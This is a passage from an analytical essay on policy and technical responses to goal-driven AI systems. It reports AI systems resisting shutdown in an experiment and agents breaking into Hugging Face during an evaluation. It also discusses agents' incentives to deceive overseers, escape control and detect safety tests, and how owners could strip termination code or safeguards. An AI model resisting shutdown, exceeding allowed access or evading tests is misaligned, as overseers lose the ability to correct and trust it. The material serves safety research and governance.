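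Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest replication, with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then asked both to complete 240 sentences. One began, "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described a murder. The effect reappeared in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it consistently when the researchers repeated the training with different random numbers.

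They also found that the models learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven runs where broad misalignment appeared, stopping training early avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned about the task. A careful developer could therefore often avoid the problem, but a malicious one has no reason to stop early.

Other replications make the picture less tidy:

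- Tice and colleagues saw emergent misalignment in all four of their main models, which have only 6.9 billion parameters. They trained on bad medical, financial and sporting advice, so the size threshold may apply only to insecure code.
- *Position* (2026) reports that training on unusual but harmless tastes also produced misaligned answers, at rates of 5.9 and 4.5 per cent. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from odd training data of any kind.
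- *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) calls the phenomenon "considerably more brittle" than earlier work implied. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to cure a model almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did something similar in four open models and produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They searched a million web documents for the source of these patterns and found stories about villains and domination. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists two rival explanations,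 that the model infers bad intent from the data or that the training process itself is responsible, and leaves the question open.

These experiments show that narrow training can sometimes shift behaviour far outside its subject, so a developer in a hurry could accidentally damage a model's deference. They are weak evidence that anyone can install a lasting goal. In most of them, the misaligned models answered most questions normally, and a model that sometimes gives malicious answers isn't necessarily pursuing a goal. Attempts to suppress the misalignment can also hide it from an inspector who doesn't try the right prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which three such methods reduced misalignment overall, but it still reappeared in response to certain prompts, some of them harmless.

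### Training a model to resist retraining

Developers can try to make a model's safeguards survive further training. O'Brien and colleagues tested two of the stronger methods. In circuit breaking, developers train the model so that harmful requests disrupt its internal activity while harmless ones leave it mostly unchanged. In latent adversarial training, they disturb the internal activity in whatever way best brings out the unwanted behaviour, and train the model to behave well despite the disturbance.

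Both methods worked about as well as any other defence until someone retrained the model. Further training quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, even when the training data was ordinary encyclopaedia text with no harmful content. Developers could therefore disable this defence by accident as well as on purpose, because companies routinely fine-tune models on their own documents.

It is hard to tell whether newer methods do better. Earlier studies used attacks and measures too different for their results to be compared, so *TamperBench* (2026) compares 21 open models under nine kinds of tampering.

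### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues removed dangerous material before training began, so that the model would never learn it and couldn't reveal it. They chose biology that could stand in for knowledge useful in making weapons. A simple program flagged any document with at least two terms from a list, and a small language model then selected which flagged documents to remove. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. A stricter version removed every flagged document, or 8 to 9 per cent of the total.

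The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered and unfiltered text, then tested them with multiple-choice questions. A model that always picked the longest answer would have scored 46 per cent on the original test, so they dropped questions whose answers other models could guess without reading the question. They also used a harder version in which the model couldn't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They performed as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects.

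The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology, more than ten times what earlier defences withstood. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this is not a large amount of retraining in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They think the main obstacle may be getting good training material, because the relatively harmless set of texts and questions they used cost over $200,000 to make.

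Filtering does not stop a model from using information that a user supplies. The filtered models could answer the biology questions when they were given the relevant passage. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the passage.

### Why a disposition is harder to remove

Filtering seems to work for facts but much less well for tendencies. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, some of the models were easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a filter can find most of the documents that teach precise scientific knowledge because they are a small share of the total, whereas a model needs no such knowledge to be toxic or to comply with a harmful request.

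Deference is also a tendency, so a fixed-goal system can ignore its owner's objections without knowing any rare fact. It needs to plan and to understand what people might do to stop it, and a model can learn both from novels, history books and business news. Filtering out all such text would leave little worth training on.

Tice and colleagues tested a gentler approach. They trained four versions of a model on different mixtures of text about AI, then asked each to choose between a good and a bad action in 4,174 situations, such as whether to avoid being shut down. They had written extra training documents about similar situations for the first group of questions but not for the second. The figures show how often each model chose the bad action before any training as a chatbot:

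| Training text | First group of questions | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones, although the extra documents made up only about 1 per cent of the text. Much of the benefit lasted through chatbot training and a further 1.9 million training conversations of quiz questions and programming tasks. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on bad advice, all four became broadly misaligned, including the one that had started with the lowest rate.

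If the same is true of deference, a developer could make it survive careless retraining but not a deliberate attempt to remove it. The evidence is limited to small models answering two-option questions about what they would do.

### Keeping the weights private

A company can avoid these problems by not publishing a model's weights. It then runs the model on its own computers, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong.

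As a compromise, a developer can release a model in stages. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, from smallest to largest, and looked for signs of misuse along the way. A company can also let the public use a model through its website first, then give the weights to selected researchers, and publish them only if nothing alarming happens. Staged release gives the developer more time to discover a problem, but it cannot undo any stage in which the weights have been released.

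Weights that a company keeps private can still be leaked or stolen. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted the weights online. Companies can reduce this risk by limiting how many people have access, encrypting the weights and capping how much data can leave the computers that hold them. The earlier example's limit of a gigabyte a day would slow down a human thief as much as a model trying to copy itself. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues at RAND described 38 ways to steal a model's weights and five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to stop most attacks by the most capable states. A stolen model is as easy to retrain as a published one, and the public may not know that anyone has it.

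### A termination code in every copy

In his December 2023 statement, Russell proposed a way to recall models after release. Regulators would shut down any system that crossed one of his red lines, which include breaking into other computers. For an open model this would mean shutting down every copy, so he concluded that copies "must be self-registering and must include regulator-activated termination code".

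The statement doesn't explain how this would work, but a system would need at least these parts:

- Each copy has its own identity and reports to a register when it starts.
- The regulator has a secret key with which it can sign an order to stop.
- Each copy checks for such an order regularly, and stops if it can't reach the register. Otherwise an owner could avoid the order by disconnecting the computer.
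- Altered versions register too, so the regulator knows which models descend from a faulty one.

A model's weights are only a list of numbers, and a separate program has to load them and carry out the calculations. That program would have to contact the register, but the owner can delete the check or load the same weights into a program that never had one.

A developer could instead train the model to stop producing useful output when it receives a particular signed message. An owner might remove this behaviour with more training. The hidden backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described might survive retraining, and a regulator could in principle use one as a secret off switch. But the owner controls what the model reads and could block the message. Anyone who stole the signing key could also disable the model for every hospital and business that relied on it.

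The proposal would therefore need hardware enforcement. If chips ran only registered models, deleting the check would make a copy unusable on them. Russell mentions his hardware proposal in the same statement. However, the chips would have to recognise a slightly altered copy as a descendant of the original, and the many chips already in use would still run unregistered models.

Even without special chips, the scheme could work as a product recall. Most businesses that run an open model would have no reason to remove the code, and would probably want to know about a serious fault. The scheme would do little against someone who had altered the model to keep it running.

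### What a four-month lead buys

Keeping a model's weights private delays other people's access to a capability only until someone publishes a model that has it. On 29 May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson reported in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's capability index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months and 7 points.

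An average can hide large differences. Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, slightly below the 153.5 that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. On a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs, open models were about seven months behind. The lag in a dangerous skill could be longer or shorter than either figure. Epoch's table dates models by release, so any time a company spends holding back a finished model adds to the delay.

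A released model can shorten the delay that chip controls impose. A small group with 100 H100s would have to wait roughly two to five years before it could train a system that originally took 10^26 FLOP. But if an open developer published an equally capable model four months after the frontier reached that level, the group could download it and retrain it in a few days. Chip controls would then delay the group for long only if they also kept open developers from training such a model, or if a law barred those developers from publishing it.

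Safeguards on closed models have the same limit. If one company stops its model from helping with an attack, an attacker may need to wait only about four months for an open model of similar ability. The delay still helps if defenders use it to fix the weaknesses the attack would exploit.

### The case for open release

Much of what researchers know about these problems comes from open models. Schreiber and Goldstein could follow the open models through training and see when misalignment began, but couldn't do this with GPT-4o because OpenAI doesn't give outsiders copies from partway through fine-tuning. Vetter and colleagues needed to look inside their models, and Sheshadri and colleagues needed to alter a model before testing auditors on it. If every company kept its weights private, outsiders would have to rely much more on companies' own accounts of how safe their models are.

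Open release also spreads power. Very few organisations can afford to train a frontier model. If they all keep their weights private, they decide who may use the technology, for what and at what price. A government could also pressure a handful of companies more easily than thousands of users. Someone who runs an open model can keep sensitive data on their own computers and needn't worry that the supplier will withdraw the model.

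In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) accept that open-weight models have both benefits and risks. They list 16 unsolved problems, from choosing training data to tracking what happens to models after release, and argue that developers should be open about their methods and tests as well as their weights.

Researchers don't always need the most capable models, and a company could give selected researchers access to its private weights, but this wouldn't fully replace open release. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment only in very large models, so they would have missed it if only small models had been open. Researchers given private access would also depend on the company that selected them.

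The argument for openness is strong for models that couldn't cause a catastrophe even with their safeguards removed. It is much weaker for a model that could, because a company that keeps such a model private by mistake can still publish it later, but it can't recall the copies once the model is published.

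## Laws and treaties against unsafe designs

Lawmakers could act against fixed-goal systems by banning the publication of dangerous models, requiring developers to follow an approved design, forbidding a whole class of system, forbidding certain behaviours, or making developers pay for the harm they cause. Each rule takes different knowledge to enforce. Lawmakers can't require a safe design until someone has invented one, but a court can award damages without knowing how the machine works.

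### Requiring an approved design

Only a required design would deal with the fixed goal directly. The software templates that Russell imagined in *Human Compatible* would work roughly like standard reactor designs in nuclear power, where a regulator studies a design once and everyone who builds to it can rely on that review. A template for assistance games might require a machine to start with a broad prior, treat objections as evidence and keep learning what people want.

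In his 2023 testimony, Russell told senators that nobody understood AI well enough to write such a rule. He called existing safety methods "highly porous" and wrote that if they were reactors, they would leak continuously and explode frequently. These methods included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.

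In the footnote where he conceded that assistance games weren't ready for a mandate, he also classed RLHF as a special case of an assistance game. A law that simply required "an assistance game" might therefore allow almost every chatbot on the market, including the ones that resisted shutdown in Palisade's experiment. Developers usually finish RLHF before release, and a machine with nothing left to learn about people's wishes has no reason to defer to them. The law would have to require systems to keep learning about people's wishes after release, and an inspector would have to confirm this in a network with no readable prior.

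A shared template would have one advantage if a single failure is enough for a catastrophe. Suppose each design has a 5 per cent chance of a hidden, fatal flaw. If 50 developers each use their own design, the chance that at least one design is flawed is 92 per cent. If they all use the same template, the chance is 5 per cent, but a flaw in the template would affect every machine built to it.

### Forbidding a class of system

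Until someone can write the template, a legislature could ban the most dangerous alternatives. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including Russell and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, proposed this in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024).

They want to stop developers from building highly capable "long-term planning agents". Michael Cohen, the lead author, explained the term on the Center for AI Policy podcast in 2024. Such an agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans, and it prefers one plan to another when it expects that plan to do more for a given goal over a long time. The argument runs like this:

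1. A sufficiently advanced agent of this kind has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control.
2. Safety tests are unlikely to reveal the danger in an agent that is capable enough.
3. Nobody knows how to build an agent that could escape but would decline to.
4. So governments should forbid developers to build such agents, and strictly control the resources they would need.

The incentive is easiest to see in reinforcement learning. An agent that people reward for good behaviour, and sometimes refuse to reward, can get more reward by taking control of it and keeping people away. The coffee robot has the same incentive, with coffee as its goal instead of reward. Earlier work by Cohen and two co-authors assumes that the agent forms hypotheses at least as well as a person does, gathers information whenever that is worthwhile, and can experiment with its own inputs without giving up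 much. It also assumes that the agent can't rule out getting a high reward by tampering with those inputs. If a takeover is possible, such an agent would probably attempt one, and would then keep using resources to make interruption less likely.

The assumption about tampering is the most open to dispute. Cohen accepts that it is much less plausible for people, many of whom would refuse to enter a machine that fed them pleasant experiences. He says nobody understands the brain well enough to explain the difference. Some training method might therefore produce agents that also refuse, though nobody can yet show which one.

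Testing whether an agent would escape requires giving it an opportunity to do so. If the opportunity is real, the agent may take it, and if it is fake, the test works only on agents that can't tell. Cohen warned that researchers could publish hundreds of papers over several years showing that their tricks work on the best agents of the day, but those papers would not show how the first agent that can detect the trick would behave.

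*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) takes the opposite view and would require tests before release. Regulators would define standard levels of agency and check, under adversarial conditions, whether a system stays controllable and within its level. The paper compares this to crash tests for cars and stress tests for banks. But a product can be designed to behave differently during a test. In 2015 US regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Mandatory tests would still be worthwhile, because they would catch failures in less capable systems and let regulators compare companies. But regulators would learn little from a pass about the systems that Cohen and colleagues want to ban.

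To apply the ban, regulators would list the capabilities that would let an agent escape control, then estimate the resources and training needed to produce them. Cohen and colleagues also propose mandatory reporting. On the podcast, Cohen suggested training compute as a crude dividing line but wouldn't commit to a figure more exact than somewhere between "10 to the 20 something" and "10 to the 30 something" FLOP.

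*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) argues that training compute is an insufficient and even misleading guide to the risk from agents that reason and plan while they run. The same trained model may answer one question or work unattended for a week. The paper proposes regulating agents by how autonomously they operate. That fits the danger better, but regulators would have to monitor how people use a model, which is harder to do from outside than counting chips.

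Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people. An imitator might calculate far more than any person to predict an essay, but its essay would be only about as good as a person's. He conceded that someone might retrain an imitator to pursue another objective and so make use of its extra ability. He called the chatbots of 2024 an "unholy hybrid" of imitation and rather weak reinforcement learning. Companies have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, so the exemption would now cover fewer models.

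The ban would also allow some agents with short horizons. In one of Cohen's designs, an agent works with a person in a sealed room and values only the reward it collects before the door opens, so it has nothing to gain from changing the world outside. The sealed room would be inconvenient for a business that needed its agent to deal with customers all day.

A capable assistance-game machine also seems to meet Cohen's definition of a long-term planning agent. It ranks plans by how well they serve a goal over time, and differs from a fixed-goal agent only in not knowing exactly what the goal is. Cohen agreed that some agents that meet the definition would be harmless, even "magnificent", and said that governments should relax the ban when researchers can tell which ones. Until then, the law would treat assistance-game machines, Russell's preferred design, the same as fixed-goal ones. Russell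 signed the proposal anyway, presumably because nobody could yet prove that a very capable machine had his design.

### Forbidding behaviours

A behavioural red line avoids having to define a class of machine. Russell's December 2023 statement listed several such lines, under which a system must not copy itself, break into other computers, reveal classified information relevant to national security or defame real people. If it did, the provider would have to withdraw it immediately and might have to pay a fine. His July testimony also called for a duty to build in a working means of shutting down the system and all its copies.

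Withdrawing a model after it defames someone is a reasonable remedy, because the victim can sue and the provider can fix the model. But a provider can't withdraw a system that has already copied itself to unknown computers. For self-replication, the useful part of the proposal is that developers would have to show regulators beforehand that their systems won't cross the lines, as makers of aircraft and medicines must show that their products are safe. Russell wrote in July that he would accept this requirement even if developers couldn't meet it.

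Taken literally, this would be a very strict law. Nobody can prove that a large language model will never break into another computer, so a regulator who insisted on proof would have to refuse all the capable ones. The four modest prohibitions would then work much like the *Science* proposal's ban. If the regulator accepted test results instead, the dilemma about testing would apply again. Russell expects the rules to push developers to research how to make systems predictable, and he describes the rules as necessary for safety but not sufficient.

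A red line against cyberattacks has to cover training and testing as well as release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during one of OpenAI's own evaluations, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late.

Russell's red lines don't forbid a fixed goal, and neither do the rules a hardware check could enforce today. The closest he comes is a duty to provide a means of termination, to which lawmakers could add a red line against resisting shutdown. An inspector could recognise a violation, but proving that one would never happen is as hard as before.

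### Making developers pay

Liability leaves the choice of design to the developer. Under negligence law, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when nobody agrees what reasonable care for a frontier model is. Under strict liability, the victim must show only that the system caused the harm. American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with explosives. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, has urged Congress to treat the development of advanced AI the same way.

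From 9 December 2026, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive will treat software, including AI, as a product. People injured by a defective product will be able to claim compensation without proving negligence, though they will still have to show that it was defective. Free software supplied outside any business will be exempt.

Suppose a precaution costs $2 billion and removes a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so a company that had to pay for all of it would take the precaution. But a company with assets of $100 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $1 billion and it would save money by taking the risk.

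Compulsory insurance can correct this, because an insurer who might have to pay the full trillion would charge the company at least $10 billion until it took the precaution. But no insurer could pay that much. The compulsory scheme for American nuclear power stations provides about $16 billion for an accident.

As a partial answer, the law professor Gabriel Weil suggested in 2024 that courts could impose punitive damages for smaller accidents that might easily have been catastrophes. Companies would then pay in advance for risks that no court could deal with afterwards. The break-in at Hugging Face would be an obvious candidate. Such damages could have a real effect on a company in a hurry, since near misses should be much more common than disasters.

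Fines would do little to deter a developer who expects the project to end in either success or human extinction. A successful developer could afford almost any fine, and nobody would be left to collect one after an extinction. Insurance fails for the same reason, and a developer working in secret wouldn't buy it anyway.

SB 1047, a California bill, would have made developers liable for disasters costing at least half a billion dollars. Cohen found it odd that investors fought the bill while calling the risks speculative, since a company whose models never did such harm would have had little to pay. The argument has some merit, though companies also feared the cost of compliance and of lawsuits they would eventually win. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

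### What the law required by December 2026

The European Union's AI Act is the strongest law in force. It applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market. Developers of models trained on more than 10^25 FLOP must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model and order its withdrawal. In August 2026, it gained the power to fine these developers.

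Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law has required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but requires reports within 72 hours. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

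China regulates AI mainly as a service to the public. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. Officials are mainly concerned with the model's output, and a technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Research that a company doesn't offer to the public falls outside the main rules.

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't a law and no court can enforce it.

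| Rules | Who they cover | What officials or auditors see | Highest penalty | Rules on how goals are built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Documents, tests and incident reports; the Commission may test models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None, but loss of control is a risk to assess |
| California | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, with most duties on those above $500 million in revenue | The company's own framework and reports | $1 million per violation | None |
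| New York, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | The company's own framework and reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
| China | Providers of generative AI to the public | Security assessments, registrations and test answers | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws | None |
| White House accord | Six companies | Internal controls, through an outside auditor | None | None reported |

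The American fines are small even for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, which takes in more than $1 million a day. A European fine could reach $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, enough to concern any board.

A developer could comply with all of these rules and still sell a fixed-goal system. The EU comes closest to addressing the problem in a voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with its law. The code calls for them to consider loss of control, including a model's tendency to resist changes to its goals. California requires developers to report when a model deceives them to get around controls, if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. A fixed-goal system might behave in these ways, but neither the code nor California's law requires a machine to be uncertain about what people want.

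The AI Act requires that people who oversee certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, be able to halt them with a stop button or something similar. The EU postponed this rule in 2026, and it now applies from December 2027 at the earliest. The rule requires a working button but doesn't address whether the system would have a reason to stop someone from pressing it.

Even with a duty to report incidents, there are gaps in what regulators know about OpenAI, one of the most closely watched companies in the world. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a public library of code. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The article suggests that legal uncertainty about which incidents count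 may be partly to blame, and recommends interpreting the law according to its purpose.

### Agreements between states

National laws apply only within a country's borders, so Russell suggested the Budapest Convention on cybercrime as an international model. The Council of Europe opened this treaty for signature in 2001, and about 80 countries have joined. Each member must outlaw certain acts, such as breaking into computers, and help the others collect evidence and extradite suspects. It must also outlaw making or selling tools designed mainly for those crimes, with an exception for authorised testing. A similar article could outlaw building or distributing AI systems that nobody can control.

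The convention applies only to people who act intentionally, so a treaty copied from it would not cover developers who built an uncontrollable system by accident. A bigger weakness is that Russia and China have never joined, so a suspect there has little to fear from it. Russell's complaint that the world is already losing to malware fairly summarizes the convention's record so far.

Russell is more hopeful about states than about criminals. He argues that every state has a clear interest in keeping AI under human control, so agreement should be possible, as it was on CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The treaty survived this large, secret breach because the gas was detectable in the air and the damage was slow. A capable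 fixed-goal system might leave no detectable trace and cause harm too quickly for a similar response.

Two public appeals in 2025 called for governments to go further. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI helped to organise, appeared in September during the UN General Assembly. Its more than 200 prominent signatories, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on red lines, with real enforcement, by the end of 2026. Governments look certain to miss that date. In October the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Russell signed the statement and said it was less a ban than a demand for adequate safety measures.

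Researchers at MIRI published a full draft treaty in November 2025. The United States and China would lead it. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. The researchers admit that the world would lose some of the benefits of AI, the United States would lose its lead, and inspections could leak secrets. They also see some risk of authoritarian abuse, though less than if AI development continues on its current course. Because the limits apply to all large training runs, the treaty would stop developers from building a deferential AI as well as a fixed-goal one.

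After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls simply an AI dialogue. The next exchange is due by November. The incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't limit what either side builds.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

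In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that a moratorium would hold. Armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They expect states to restrain one another by threatening sabotage instead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

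A state that feared a rival's project could respond in stages:

1. It spies on the developer's staff, messages and buildings.
2. It secretly damages the training run, for instance by corrupting data or making chips fail more often.
3. It openly attacks the data centre or its power supply with cyberweapons.
4. It bombs the data centre.
5. It attacks many data centres or threatens other things the rival values.

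Hendrycks and colleagues think that a rival couldn't easily protect itself. Building a large data centre underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get in. They recommend that states agree on the stages in advance, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs a chatbot. They expect the stalemate to be temporary, and see inspection as part of how it could end.

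Sabotage has a great advantage over a treaty because it doesn't require the target's consent, but it doesn't reward safer designs. A rival state with a powerful AI would be a threat whether it lost control of the AI or kept it, so a country that built a perfectly deferential machine could also expect an attack.

Critics doubt that the nuclear comparison holds. Nuclear retaliation follows a missile launch, which is hard to miss, whereas a state relying on MAIM has to attack first, based on its judgement of when someone else's software is becoming dangerous. Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that this creates an observability problem, since an intelligence agency could miss a real breakthrough or imagine one. Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND also questioned whether the arrangement would be stable. Secret sabotage makes matters worse, because it can't deter states that don't notice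 it.

Corrupting a rival's training run could also backfire. Experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that an attacker who poisoned a rival's data might produce a model that was just as capable but harder to control.

### A secret project in a state that has signed nothing

A well-funded group working in secret, in a country that has joined no agreement, is a hard case for all these measures. With 10,000 hidden H100s, for example, such a group would need about 290 days to finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

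An approved template won't stop this group, because the group won't ask for approval. The European and American laws apply to companies with customers or offices within those governments' reach, and the group has neither. Regulators enforce red lines when they see a violation, and a lawsuit requires a court with jurisdiction over the defendant. If the host government protects the group, other governments can't use a treaty like the Budapest Convention to obtain evidence or arrests.

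The *Science* proposal does better because it would control resources as well as developers. Cohen said that a government facing a foreign project could restrict its access to what it needs, or negotiate a treaty with verification. Restricting access doesn't require the host country's agreement. Chip makers, cloud providers, banks and publishers of open models mostly operate in countries that could sign, and those countries can punish them for supplying the group. Even if the law can't be enforced against the group itself, it may still delay the group's chip purchases and make them more expensive, though this advantage is largely gone once the group has its chips.

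MIRI's draft treaty would let its members take protective action against outsiders. In an emergency, this could look much like MAIM. Both depend on finding the project. If foreign intelligence services had a 10 per cent chance of discovering it each month, the group would finish undetected about 37 per cent of the time. If the group started with a published model and needed only a few days of retraining, the services would almost certainly be too late.

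Discovering a project wouldn't guarantee that it could be stopped either. Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM needs powerful AI to stay in the hands of "rational actors", and they rely on chip security to keep it from terrorists and small rogue states. A group that expects to win or die may ignore a threat of sabotage. Another state could still disable the data centre, but if the host country had nuclear weapons, the attacker would risk war to stop a project it might have misjudged.

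### What an imperfect law is worth

Russell compares laws against unsafe AI designs with murder laws, which are worth having even though some people break them. A single breach here may be irreversible, so a law can't guarantee safety, but it can still delay a catastrophe. In the earlier example of 50 developers, the average wait for the first catastrophe would be about a year and a half. If laws made each developer five times less likely to build a catastrophic system, the average wait would be about five and a half years.

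Those extra four years would help a great deal if people used them to develop a template that regulators could require, or inspections that worked. They would help much less if chips and algorithms kept improving, because more groups could build such a system each year, and many of them would be beyond the reach of any law.

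## Using other AI systems to stop one that has been built

If someone builds a dangerous fixed-goal system despite rules and inspections, people might use other AI systems to stop it. In *Human Compatible*, Russell describes a proposal, which he attributes to Nick Bostrom and others, to use beneficial superintelligent systems to find and destroy any that are malicious or misbehaving. Careful developers would presumably have access to most of the world's computers, money and factories, so a fixed-goal system would start with far fewer resources than its opponents.

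Russell agrees that people should use whatever tools they have, while restricting personal freedom as little as possible. But he finds the image of people huddling in bunkers while superintelligences fight "hardly reassuring", even if some of the machines are on the human side. He would much rather stop malicious AI early. He suggests a campaign against cybercrime, partly to spread the idea that building an uncontrolled AI is suicidal, like creating a pandemic organism.

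He objects to what people would suffer in such a fight, even if their side won. It is also far from certain that their side would win.

### Ninety-nine per cent of the resources

Even if defenders held 99 per cent of the world's resources, a fixed-goal system with the other 1 per cent could attack many times and would need to succeed only once. If the attempts were independent, its chance of at least one success would rise with their number, just as the risk discussed earlier rises with the number of developers.

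| Share of attempts the defenders stop | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Defenders with 99 per cent of the resources may stop fewer than 99 per cent of attacks, because they have to protect every target while the attacker can choose one. Suppose there are 1,000 targets worth attacking, such as power grids, water systems and laboratories. Defenders with 99 units of resources can devote about 0.1 units to each, while an attacker with one unit can use all of it on a single target, where it will have about ten times the defenders' resources. The defenders can match the attacker at every target only if there are 99 or fewer.

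But defenders who are warned which target is next can concentrate their resources there and have 99 times as much as the attacker. Warning also helps if it lets them end the whole campaign. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of succeeding and a probability d of getting the attacker caught and shut down for good. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then at most p/(p + d), however many attempts it makes. With p at 1 per cent, this limit is 50 per cent if d is also 1 per cent, 9 per cent if d is 10 per cent, and 2 per cent if d is 50 per cent. But an attacker that has copied itself to other computers can survive being caught at one of them.

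The balance between attack and defence also differs between fields. Software favours defenders in one respect, because a single repair can protect every copy of a program. Defence is much harder in biology. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December. A more intelligent defender might have shortened the trials and the manufacturing, but it would still have had to vaccinate people while the virus spread on its own.

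### Copying the attacker's strategy

The AI researcher Paul Christiano set out the optimistic case in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that if an unaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from people's, uses any strategy to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could use an analogous strategy and gain about as much. Suppose people hold 99 per cent of the world's resources and divide into 99 groups, each as strong as the AI. If every group copies the AI's strategy, then by symmetry each can expect the same share of influence as the AI, so people can expect to keep 99 per cent in total.

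The name comes from a proof about board games such as Hex, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy herself. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have a winning strategy.

The assumption is about who controls the future in the long run. Even if it holds, an AI that ended up with only 1 per cent of the influence could have killed millions of people along the way.

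The assumption can also fail because it is probably easier to train a machine to pursue a goal that is easy to check, such as a bank balance, than to serve what people would want after careful thought. The attacker might then get a more capable machine for the same money. Simple goals may also be easier for institutions and alliances to organise around. People also need food, clean air and each other, while a machine that doesn't need people can use weapons that kill them and leave computers intact.

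Persuasion is a particular problem for a defending AI that defers to its owner. Instead of defeating the AI, the attacker can persuade the owner to switch it off, or send it a convincing order in the owner's name. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell for most of the fake shutdown requests in Biyani and colleagues' tests.

The symmetry argument holds only if one side's gain is always the other's loss, but in a war both sides can lose. Suppose the attacker threatens to release a lethal virus unless people hand over some of their resources, and people think there is a 10 per cent chance that it would do so and kill everyone. Refusing would lose them an expected 9.9 of their 99 points, so by this calculation they should hand over anything less than that. The attacker risks only its one point, and perhaps not even that if it can run without people. A deferential system can't copy this strategy, because it would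 be threatening to destroy what it is trying to protect. A reputation for never giving in would help only if the attacker believed it.

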